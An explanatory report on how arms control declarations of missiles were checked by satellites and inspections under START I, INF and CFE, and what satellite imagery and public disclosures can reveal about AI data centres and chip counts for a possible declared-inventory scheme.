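The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017, since updated). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped supplying data. The United States responded that June by withholding information on the status and locations of its missiles and launchers, according to Al Jazeera's *US cuts data sharing with Russia under New START nuclear deal*. It continued to give notice of missile launches.

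American officials had long said they could do without some of the information from Russia. When the treaty was new, Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need data from Russian missile tests to verify compliance. Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, said it could do without monitors at Votkinsk because of its "very good history" with START. Both were defending a treaty that the Senate had yet to approve. They also assumed that declarations and inspections would continue, so neither was saying that satellites alone would be enough.

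The State Department was more cautious in a January 2023 report to Congress. Inspections had been on hold since 2020, though Russia was still supplying data. The department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2022, but it judged that Russia had not significantly exceeded the treaty's limits. It was less sure about warheads because satellites cannot count them inside a missile.

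New START expired in February 2026, and its requirement to exchange data ended with it. The 1988 agreement on missile launches is separate and did not lapse with the treaty, but launch notices don't cover how many weapons a country has or where it keeps them. The last declarations are still a starting point for those numbers and locations, but they become less reliable as weapons move and new ones enter service. An analyst who now finds 23 bombers at a base last declared to have 20 has no notice to show whether the other three are visitors, transfers or new aircraft.

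## How were the START I declarations tested, and what could a false one hide?

When the first full START I figures arrived in January 1995, American analysts probably had files on most of the sites listed, since satellites had been photographing Soviet bases for more than thirty years. To test the declaration, analysts had to look for declared sites that were missing from their files and for sites in their files that were missing from the declaration.

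### From a line in the data base to an inspection

| Step | The analyst's task | Basis for this account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match each declared site to one already known from photographs | Reconstruction from the treaty's rules on coordinates |
| 2 | Compare the visible weapons and buildings with the entry and the site diagram | Reconstruction from the treaty's rules on data and diagrams |
| 3 | List the mismatches and look for innocent explanations, such as a recent transfer | Reconstruction from the rules on notifications |
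| 4 | Order new photographs, ask the other side to explain, or request a display or an inspection | Official American papers |

The treaty's rules imply that analysts followed the first three steps, which resemble the work done under SALT. The official papers on START I describe inspections, displays and diplomatic questions, but not the desk work that came before them.

Suppose Russia declares 12 missiles in storage at a depot with three missile buildings. An analyst checks the declared position, accurate to about a kilometre, and finds a depot already on file. The photographs show four long buildings. Russia may have legitimately left the fourth off the site diagram because the building is too small to hold a missile or newer than the diagram, or Russia may have omitted it to hide something. Older photographs can show when the building went up, and its shadow gives a rough height. If the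 building is still unexplained, the United States can raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission or send inspectors to the depot.

No photograph will show whether the three declared buildings hold 12 missiles or 20.

The analyst also has to check the sites on file that match no entry in the declaration. Most will have an ordinary explanation, such as a base that closed years ago. This is the step that can expose an undeclared site, but only if a satellite has photographed the place and somebody has recognised it as a missile site.

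### Inspections as tests of the data

Baseline inspections tested the opening figures at each declared facility. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1997), which covers events up to November 1995, the inspections were due to begin on 19 January 1995. Russia asked to wait until 15 April because of severe winter weather and unfinished preparations, and the parties agreed to a 1 March start. The inspections ended on 28 June. Russia, and on one occasion Ukraine, carried out 35 inspections in the United States.

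By then the entries were nearly seven months old, so the last inspectors also needed the notices sent since December to allow for changes.

After that, each side could make up to 15 data update inspections a year to check the latest figures for a facility. In the final treaty, suspect-site inspections were meant to find covert assembly of mobile ICBMs or their first stages. They gave inspectors no general right to enter any building in the country.

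The United States "spot-checked" the declared data with 39 inspections in the 13 months to the end of 2001, according to the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements and Nonproliferation Agreements*. Twenty-nine were in Russia, nine in Ukraine and one in Kazakhstan. Twenty-eight were at short notice, and 11 followed notifications from Russia or Ukraine. Russia also displayed mobile missiles in the open for American satellites seven times.

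### Why satellites came first

In March 1990 Martin Faga, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, wrote that satellites would remain the primary basis for monitoring all arms control treaties. Inspections were important, he wrote in the office's *Suspect Site Inspection (SSI) For START* (1990), but could not substitute for the "access, coverage and timeliness" of reconnaissance from space.

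An American study from before the INF Treaty, *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF Treaty*, had similarly treated inspection as a supplement to satellites, useful for resolving ambiguities that the satellites had revealed, because inspectors can examine an object at close range but only where the other side lets them in.

Faga also had reason to play down inspections, because Soviet inspectors might learn about secret American satellites. His office wanted a clear right to refuse them entry to some of its sites. It also wanted a week to decide whether to admit them and, if it did, three weeks to prepare and a limit of about eight hours on the visit.

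A missile could easily leave a building in those four weeks. According to the memorandum, if the United States suspected Soviet cheating, it would watch the site closely by satellite and other means while it waited. This is only partly convincing, because a photographic satellite is overhead for minutes at a time and a missile inside a closed vehicle looks like any other large load.

The office also proposed that a request name the suspect building and include some evidence of illegal missile activity. Under that rule, inspectors could have confirmed a suspicion raised by a satellite photograph but would have had little chance of finding anything the satellites had missed.

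On coverage, though, Faga was plainly right. A few dozen visits a year cannot replace photographs of a whole country.

The memorandum also shows that an innocent site could easily look suspicious. Some buildings where American contractors assembled satellites were large enough for work on missiles that START limited, and some shipping containers were larger than those missiles. A Soviet analyst looking for undeclared missile sites would have had good reason to flag these places, even though the United States could justifiably have refused a visit.

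### What turned up under START I

Before the Senate voted on START I in 1992, its intelligence committee reported in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* that U.S. intelligence agencies were confident they could monitor most of the treaty well. But the agencies had less than high confidence in their ability to monitor non-deployed mobile ICBMs, the number of warheads actually on some missiles, and some of the rules on cruise missiles and the bombers that carried them.

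Some of the later disputes were in the areas the committee had named. The State Department reported that the two sides still disagreed in 2001 about when a road-mobile launcher began to count under the treaty, which affected the totals in the data base. American inspectors had also struggled to confirm that some Russian missiles carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to them. Many of the unresolved issues dated from the treaty's first year.

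The inspected side could also be at fault. At the Vandenberg test range, Russian inspectors came across a covered object they could not identify. Their American escorts should have let them measure it but did not. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported that the United States later concluded it had broken the express terms of the treaty.

Neither report names a Russian base where inspectors found more missiles than Russia had declared. But the details of the 1995 findings are in classified annexes, so the public record cannot rule out a false entry.

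Silos produced the clearest success. Of the 308 SS-18 silo launchers in the original Soviet declaration, 104 in Kazakhstan and 54 in Russia were gone by the end of November 2001:

308 − 104 − 54 = 150

That was four below the treaty's limit. American analysts could check every part of this sum, because they could see the original silos from above, watch crews destroy some of them, and count the rest. The opening figure was still useful eleven years after the Soviet Union declared it.

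### Missiles under a roof

Stored missiles leave no such trail, and from orbit a depot looks the same whether it is full or half empty. The treaty allows stored missiles only at certain kinds of facility, and its rules for counting them are clear enough. If a party stores a missile in separate stages, for example, the first stage counts as the missile, according to the treaty text posted by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation. But an inspector has to be inside the right building to apply these rules.

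Production was also hard to judge from satellite images. A background paper in the National Reconnaissance Office's *START Treaty* (1990) described the equipment for making solid-fuel rocket motors as identical for nuclear missiles and space launchers. An analyst could recognise a motor plant but could not tell from its equipment which kind of motor it was making. American monitors at the Votkinsk missile factory partly filled this gap, but they could not do so at an undeclared factory.

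The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said space launchers raised the most serious American concern of START I's first year. Some of them used the first stage of an ICBM or SLBM. If the treaty had stopped counting these rockets, a party could have kept usable missiles outside the data base by calling them space launchers. In September 1995 the parties formally acknowledged that rockets with these first stages still counted as missiles of the same type.

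The CIA was pessimistic about detecting hidden missiles well before START I. In January 1987 its acting head, Robert Gates, sent the White House a paper on a proposal to abolish all ballistic missiles. In *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates to the President’s Assistant*, he wrote that American intelligence would have "low or very low confidence" of detecting missiles stored at undeclared places, even with fairly comprehensive inspections, and that the Soviet Union could stockpile up to several hundred without much risk.

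The paper ranked ways of cheating by how hard they would be to monitor during the years when missiles would still be legal but limited. Stockpiling extra mobile ICBMs and launchers was the hardest, and testing new weapons was the easiest. The paper also concluded that a numerical limit was probably harder to check than a ban. A single missile is enough to prove that a ban has been violated, but to prove that a limit has been violated, an analyst must show that there are more missiles than the limit allows.

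American analysts sometimes knew where to look and still could not tell whether missiles were there. For years they tried to establish whether the Soviet Union had SS-16s, another mobile ICBM, at the Plesetsk test range. About 50 missiles were at issue. Plesetsk was under regular surveillance, but Gates's paper reported that nobody had ever settled the question.

Defenders of START thought these gaps mattered less than they seemed. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying START* argued that both sides would keep forces so large that only large-scale cheating could matter militarily, and that satellites and inspections together would easily detect it. It accepted that mobile ICBMs would be harder to count than silos.

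The disagreement is mostly about how much cheating would matter. The CIA paper suggested that military planners should assume a hidden force of about 50 rail-mobile launchers, each with a ten-warhead missile. Those 500 warheads could be decisive in a world without ballistic missiles, which was the paper's subject, but probably not under START I, where they would equal about 8 per cent of the limit of 6,000. The Arms Control Association therefore had the better argument about START I as a whole, though the declared figures for stored missiles are no easier to check as a result.

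### How many SS-20s?

The INF Treaty of 1987 had already produced a public argument over stored missiles. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and required each side to declare how many it had. The main Soviet missile among those banned was the SS-20, which was mobile and carried three warheads.

American agencies could not agree on the number. A New York City Tribune article of 4 February 1988, a copy of which is in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), gave these figures, mostly from unnamed officials:

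| Estimate or declaration | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| State Department and CIA, 1987 | 550–600 |
| Soviet declaration | 650 |
| State Department and CIA, revised | 700 |
| Draft national intelligence estimate, 1988 | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000–1,200 |

The difference was mainly in the number of spare missiles. The Pentagon assumed at least one spare for each launcher, which according to the article made 800 to 900 missiles in the field. That implies 400 to 450 launchers. If each held one missile, the Soviet total included 200 to 250 spares. The paper that Gates sent a year earlier had estimated that about 175 to 525 missiles were outside launchers. The higher figures required storage sites that American intelligence had not found, but the paper called this "a real possibility".

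The Soviet declaration also influenced the estimates that were supposed to test it. After Moscow declared 650, the State Department and the CIA raised their own estimate to 700. Treating the declaration as new evidence was reasonable, especially since it was higher than their old estimate, but it meant that the new estimate could not independently support the Soviet number.

The Tribune also reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate, and that the agency head had refused. If the report was right, officials were trying to fit an estimate to a declaration, which would have made comparing the two worthless.

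Paul Nitze, a senior American arms control adviser, conceded in a December 1987 speech that the treaty could not guarantee that no missile was hidden. He argued that a hidden force would decay because the Soviet Union could not test the missiles, train crews or maintain bases without detection. According to the CIA paper, stored missiles would also become less reliable, but the Soviet Union could disguise some of the testing as work on permitted rockets.

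The Soviet Union destroyed the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency. Four of these were probably added to the data after signing. American inspectors were entitled to visit 130 Soviet missile sites and related facilities, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The State Department's report on 2001 identified no outstanding compliance issues under the treaty.

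The Soviet figure was therefore probably about right. But the destruction of 654 declared missiles does not rule out an original total of 950, because inspectors counted only the missiles the Soviet Union presented. The fact that no extra missiles were found later is better evidence, but it is still weak because missiles are so easy to store.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

Some SS-23s, which were shorter-range missiles, did exist outside the declaration. The Soviet Union declared 200 when it signed the INF Treaty and 239 when the treaty entered into force. In October 1989 it reported that it had destroyed them all. The following March, SS-23s turned up in East Germany, and it emerged that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had them.

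Two accounts differ on who found the SS-23 missiles, and neither credits a satellite. In *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, credited Eastern Europe's new governments and said that American intelligence did not know the missiles existed until the East Germans announced that they were destroying some. But *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990), a Newsday report in the Roanoke Times, quoted American sources who said that a US military mission had photographed a battalion of the missiles while driving through East Germany.

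Early statements by local officials suggested that there might be as many as 100, which would have brought the total to 339, about 42 per cent more than the 239 Moscow had declared. The later figure was under 50.

Hyde, a critic of arms control, used the episode to argue that treaties were getting ahead of the ability to check them, but he conceded that the transfers might have been legal. The State Department later took the view that the Soviet Union had not violated the treaty, because it had handed over the missiles before signing. The East European countries were not parties to the treaty. The Soviet list may therefore have accurately stated what the Soviet Union owned while giving a false impression of how many SS-23s would be left in Europe.

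An inspector could have visited every declared SS-23 site and confirmed every number without learning about missiles that belonged to another country. Hyde thought American intelligence had accepted the original figure of 200 too readily. The Pentagon's published estimate had been only "over 75".

The SS-23 affair took more than a decade to settle. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed their missiles in the 1990s, and Slovakia finished destroying its own in October 2000 with American money. Bulgaria, the last known holder, had disabled its missiles by the end of 2002 but still had to destroy the motors.

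### Tanks beyond the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, led to a similar argument over tanks and artillery. It limited several kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains, and each country declared what it had there. Western governments compared the Soviet figures with their own intelligence and concluded that some equipment was missing.

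Before the signing, the Soviet Union had moved large numbers of weapons, including tanks, east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. It had also assigned some army units to the navy and argued that their equipment did not count. American analysts could know exactly where the tanks were and still disagree with Moscow about whether they belonged in the declaration.

*Verification Technologies* (1991), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, mentioned "evidence of bad faith" over the new treaty. It cited a March 1991 press report that a dispute over figures had suspended the treaty. The dispute appeared to be over by July, when the study came out. In June the Soviet Union had agreed to count the disputed naval equipment against its limits and to destroy some of the weapons it had moved east. By late 1995 Russia had disposed of almost 7,000 tanks, armoured vehicles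 and artillery pieces beyond the Urals, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

The Soviet Union had more reason to resolve this discrepancy than the one over the SS-23s, because the other governments knew about it before ratifying the treaty and could delay ratification until they had an answer.

### Fifteen visits to sixty sites

A party can also put a false figure on an otherwise accurate list. Suppose Russia declares 60 sites, three with false entries, and inspectors visit 15 different sites in a year, chosen at random.

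The chance that the first false site escapes a visit is 45 in 60, because the inspectors leave out 45 sites. If it does escape, 44 of the other 59 sites are also ones they leave out, so the chance for the second is 44 in 59. For the third it is 43 in 58. The chance that all three escape is:

45/60 × 44/59 × 43/58 ≈ 0.415

The chance of visiting at least one of them is therefore 1 − 0.415 = 0.585, or about 59 per cent. It depends heavily on how many entries are false:

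| False entries among 60 | Chance of visiting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 84% |

A visit does not always expose a false entry. If inspectors recognise one on four visits out of five, the chance of catching at least one of the three falls from 59 to about 49 per cent. But inspectors return, and if the same three entries stay false for a second year and the inspectors draw a new random sample of 15, they have about an 83 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the three sites over the two years.

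Photographs can improve the odds much more. Suppose that analysts find something odd at 20 of the 60 sites, including all three with false entries. If the inspectors choose their 15 visits from those 20, the chance of missing all three is 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18, which is less than 1 per cent. The assumption that all three sites look odd is favourable, because if a false entry concerns the number of missiles in a closed shed, the site may look normal from above.

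Suppose that all 60 entries are correct but Russia has missiles at a 61st site. A data update inspection will never visit that site, even if inspectors go to all 60 declared sites every year. Somebody has to find it first, by searching satellite photographs or, as with the SS-23s, from a passing car or through a new government's announcement.

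## What can satellites and existing disclosures establish about AI data centres?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of buildings close together, that houses chips specialised for training and running AI models. Many of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, but Google, Amazon and Huawei also use their own designs. No treaty requires a government to declare how many it has, but some of the information for a declaration already exists. Researchers estimate the size of data centres from satellite images, and companies and regulators publish or collect some of the figures.

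Chips are as hard to count from orbit as stored missiles, because both are under a roof. But a stored missile needs very little from outside, whereas a large data centre needs a great deal of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the largest sites have a capacity of more than 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough for a city the size of San Diego.

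### What shows from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the features an analyst looks for at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW:

| Feature | Appearance from above | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building, usually with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse looks similar, but has lorries and loading bays |
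| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | Not every cooling system needs them |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | The fans are clear only in very sharp images |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the hall | They have no strong distinguishing marks |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be far from the site |
| Substation | A grey yard with transformers and steel frames | It may be indoors, or serve a neighbour |

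Analysts need images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to see most of these features, and such images can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels, which are enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Analysts can follow a site in the free images and buy a sharper one when they need to count fans, a division of work similar to that between CORONA and GAMBIT.

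Satellite images are most useful during construction, when a site goes from cleared land to foundations, steel frame, roof and cooling plant. The open foundations may briefly show where the rows of computer racks will stand. Once the roof is on, ordinary photographs don't show the type or number of chips, or what they are computing. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that this made satellite images of limited use for tracking computing power. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images can't show the chips, but considers them good enough to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

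Analysts probably could not find data centres without already knowing roughly where they are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes some successes, but all of them started from a clue. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the group's analysts searched images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They would probably have missed a smaller data centre in an ordinary city building.

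### Ajman

In October 2024 the developer Khazna Data Centers announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with images from Sentinel-2 and sharper ones on Google Earth:

| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | | Two fenced construction yards |
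| 14 October 2024 | | The outline of the site and a dark line across the ground |
| 15 October 2024 | Construction has begun; operation due by the third quarter of 2025 | |
| 16 November 2024 | | The dark line is a road under construction |
| 3 April 2025 | | Foundations unfinished |
| 21 April 2025 | "Steel structures" complete; initial phase due in December 2026 | |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over the foundation layer |
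| 22 August 2025 | | Steel frame nearing completion, with the eastern end still bare |
| 13 November 2025 | | Roof well advanced |

The first announcement was accurate, since the ground had visibly changed by the day before. The 21 April claim that the steel frame was complete was inaccurate, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. The study argues this from an image showing unfinished foundations on 3 April, but that image is 18 days older than the claim, so it isn't conclusive. The August image is better evidence because it shows the frame still going up four months after the claim.

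Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". American analysts had a similar problem in 1973, when they could see the new Soviet silos but could not tell whether "launcher" was the right word for them.

The opening date also slipped. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Counting from October 2024, that puts commissioning between April 2026 and April 2027, so Khazna's original date was much too early and December 2026 was plausible.

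A developer wants customers and investors, so it has a reason to announce progress early. Ajman is therefore a good test of whether images can expose an exaggeration. It is a weaker test of whether images could expose a government hiding capacity, because such a government would not announce the site.

### Colossus

The study's other case is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in a former Electrolux building. Here the equipment on the site did not match the company's permits. In 2024 xAI was eligible for permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, on 31 March 2025 showed 35.

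According to the study, this was a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it obtained approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 showed 12 turbines. Outsiders could use the permit as a declared baseline for checking that count. A satellite could also have supplied the first count, but somebody had to suspect a problem before anyone paid for images. The October image cannot show how many hours the turbines ran.

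The substations allowed a rough test of estimating power by eye. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image marking an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a planned 150 MW one. The October 2025 image shows a third substation about the size of the planned one, which suggests that it could also supply about 150 MW. That estimate matched the utility's May 2025 announcement that it expected to provide another 150 MW that autumn, but it depended on the utility having published the capacity of a similar, neighbouring substation.

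### Counting fans

Epoch AI now makes this kind of estimate routinely. In December 2026 its database covered 96 data centres, up from the 86 that its *AI data centers* reported in September. The 96 centres had a combined IT power (the capacity to run computers and networking equipment) of 15.1 gigawatts (GW), or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads.

For most sites the group starts with the cooling plant. It estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products. It then applies two formulas:

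IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit put the water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons a minute per ton of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton:

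144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

Few estimates are that close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI could compare its results with another value, they ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of that value, and it expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be correct to within a factor of 1.4. But it adjusted the model partly to fit those comparison values, so the model may be less accurate at unfamiliar sites.

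Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI therefore looks for other evidence. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas site used by OpenAI, it had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building and chose 147 MW.

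The method contradicted another announcement in January 2026, when Musk said that Colossus 2, a second and larger Memphis site, had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed cooling for only 350 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the IT power available that month at 239 MW, rising to 946 MW by mid-June. As at Ajman, the company had announced something it was still building.

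Images can sometimes show that a site is running. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a site in Inner Mongolia, China, analysts looked for coloured streaks on the cooling fans, a sign that the blades were moving when the satellite passed. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above the towers of one building but not above those of a second, which still had a crane over it. They judged the second building operational in May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August they estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power.

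Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It bases this figure on a comparison of the sites with its estimate of all AI chips sold. American analysts had no sales figures for Soviet missiles, so completeness is easier to judge here. Even so, the missing sites could hold anything from about a fifth of the world's capacity to more than two-thirds.

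### From megawatts to chips

To estimate how many chips a site holds, Epoch AI divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. For many servers, it multiplies the chip's own rating by 1.74 to cover processors, memory and networking. A chip rated at 1 kilowatt (kW) therefore needs 1.74 kW, and a site with 300 MW of IT power would hold about 172,000 of them.

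At roughly 1.5 to 2 kW per chip, the same site would have 150,000 to 200,000 chips. More recent figures are available for the two Memphis data centres. Those for Colossus 1, the original site, come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Those for Colossus 2 come from the stock-market listing document filed by SpaceX, which now owns the site. The filing lists 210 MW for the first group of chips and 220 MW for the second. Epoch AI assumes these figures cover only the servers and adds 14 per cent for other IT equipment.

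| Chips | Number | IT power | IT power per chip | Chips in a 300 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 1.39 kW | 216,000 |
| Nvidia GB200, Colossus 2, first group | 110,000 | 239 MW | 2.18 kW | 138,000 |
| Nvidia GB300, Colossus 2, second group | 110,000 | 251 MW | 2.28 kW | 131,000 |

Figures from the AI company Anthropic, which rents Colossus 1, support the first row. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* (May 2026) gives more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kW per GPU. Both numbers are lower bounds, so the ratio is approximate.

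The choice of chip alone therefore gives a range of 131,000 to 216,000. The range widens further if an analyst does not know exactly what the 300 MW measures or how fully the site is equipped:

| What is known about the 300 MW | Fewest chips (GB300) | Most chips (H100 and H200) |
|---|---|---|
| It is IT capacity, and every rack is full | 131,000 | 216,000 |
| It is IT capacity, and 76 per cent of racks are full | 100,000 | 164,000 |
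| It is total facility capacity, with a peak PUE of 1.4 | 94,000 | 154,000 |
| It is an estimate of IT capacity from cooling, within a factor of 1.4 | 94,000 | 302,000 |
| It is average IT consumption, at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity | 164,000 | 360,000 |

Epoch AI took the 76 per cent figure from the reported occupancy for the area around Horinger and applied it to Huawei's buildings there. The range of 60 to 80 per cent is Epoch AI's estimate of the average share of capacity that data centres use, after idle time and maintenance. The last row would apply to an analyst who had electricity bills instead of photographs. Idle chips use less power but are still installed, so the analyst has to assume a larger site than one calculated from the bills alone.

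Even a correct chip count would be a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI converts its totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance. It estimates that Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Colossus 2 about 1,180. Two 300 MW sites might have equally large cooling plants, but one with Horinger's mix of Huawei chips would have the equivalent of about 143,000 H100s, and one with Colossus 2's Nvidia chips about 353,000.

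The cooling plant can also change while the chips stay where they are. In September 2025, workers at Colossus 1 removed some chillers while adding cooling towers. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power fell from 340 to 268 MW, and its estimate of computing capacity fell by almost a quarter. Both estimates returned to their earlier levels in November. The number of installed chips probably did not change, though some may have been switched off.

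It is even harder to tell from satellite images how a site is used. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for itself. Epoch AI examined an image from 15 June and found no major change since February except some solar panels next to the building.

An analyst could still use these estimates to test a company's figure, but could more easily show that it was too high than too low. If a company claimed 220,000 GB300s at a site with cooling for 100 MW, the claim would be false, because the chips would need about 500 MW. If it declared 50,000 at a site with cooling for 300 MW, the analyst would have reason to ask about undeclared chips but no proof of them, since the company might have installed the cooling before the rest of the chips arrived.

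Estimates and disclosures are also becoming hard to separate, as they did with the SS-20. Epoch AI's total of 946 MW for Colossus 2 relies on SpaceX's filing. Epoch had estimated about 850 MW from its own count of the cooling plant and about 900 MW from its count of the turbines. These two figures support the filing fairly well, but a test of the filing should use them rather than the 946 MW total.

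### Who already declares what

The most systematic scheme is in the European Union, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). It covers every data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. At the rates above, that is a room with about 220 to 360 AI chips, far smaller than anything analysts could reliably pick out from orbit. The table compares this scheme with other kinds of disclosure:

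| Disclosure | Recipient | Site | Quantity | Date | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Commission and national government | Name and municipality | IT power, floor area, energy use | Previous calendar year | Yearly, by 15 May |
| SpaceX's filing on Colossus 2 | Investors and the public | Named site | Chips and megawatts by group | No exact count date | No regular chip count |
| Anthropic's statement on Colossus 1 | The public | Named site | Minimum chips and megawatts | May 2026 | None promised |
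| US local permits | Local authorities, often the public | Usually an address | Generators, turbines, sometimes buildings | Date of the permit | When plans need a new permit |
| Reported chip-export agreements with the UAE | The two governments and the buyers | Country and likely buyers | Chips allowed per year | Yearly allowance | Not public |
| Company directories, such as Google's | The public | Listed locations | No chip count | Varies | At the company's discretion |

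The EU scheme comes closest to a START-style inventory, but its data suit energy policy better than chip counting. If installed IT power changed during the year, operators report a weighted average. A site that ran at 20 MW for six months and 100 MW for the next six would report 60 MW, although it never operated at that level. Reporting is also slow, because an operator can wait until May 2027 to report chips installed in January 2026.

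The Commission and the national government must keep each site's entry confidential, and the public database contains only national and EU totals. Operators must separately publish some information, with exceptions for trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, published on 21 September 2026, would add public labels for individual sites, covering matters such as energy, water and waste heat. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the first labels should appear in 2027, after a two-month review by the European Parliament and the Council.

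The US government publishes a monthly inventory of power plants but no such record for data centres, according to SynMax's *How accurate is our data center forecasting*. SynMax sells satellite tracking of data centres, so it benefits from this gap. Local permits partly fill the gap, and they were essential at Colossus, but counties differ in what they put online. Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop* reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency was trying to drop a disclosure requirement that alerts communities before construction starts.

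Company filings have the best chip counts, but companies can largely choose which details to include. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reported that an earlier draft put the cost of the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt. SpaceX removed that figure before publication but kept the chip counts. A count of "approximately 110,000" is too imprecise to reveal a discrepancy of a few hundred chips.

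Export licences could give governments more precise records because they concern particular sales. But a licence only permits a shipment and does not prove where the buyer installed the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* had to rely on reports of agreements that seem to let the Emirati company G42, the American company Oracle, or both buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reported that in 2026 the Trump administration began allowing certain Emirati companies, including G42, to buy advanced chips without seeking approval for each purchase. Washington will have fewer records of individual sales to these companies unless it requires other reports from them.

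The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would have required advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before they could be exported. Licence holders would have had to report any credible information that a chip had gone somewhere else. The bill applied only to exports, so it would not have covered the chips in Memphis.

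## What could a declared inventory of AI chips borrow from these treaties?

Researchers have drafted several schemes in which governments would declare the AI chips on their own territory, not only the ones they export, but no government has adopted any of them. Most of the schemes follow the same two steps as START I, in which a government lists what it has and others check that the list is correct and complete.

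### What governments would declare

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the simplest version of a declared chip inventory. Each country reports where its AI data centres are, counts the chips in them and keeps a register up to date. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If chips might move between visits, the inspectors can install cameras. All of this would work with existing technology.

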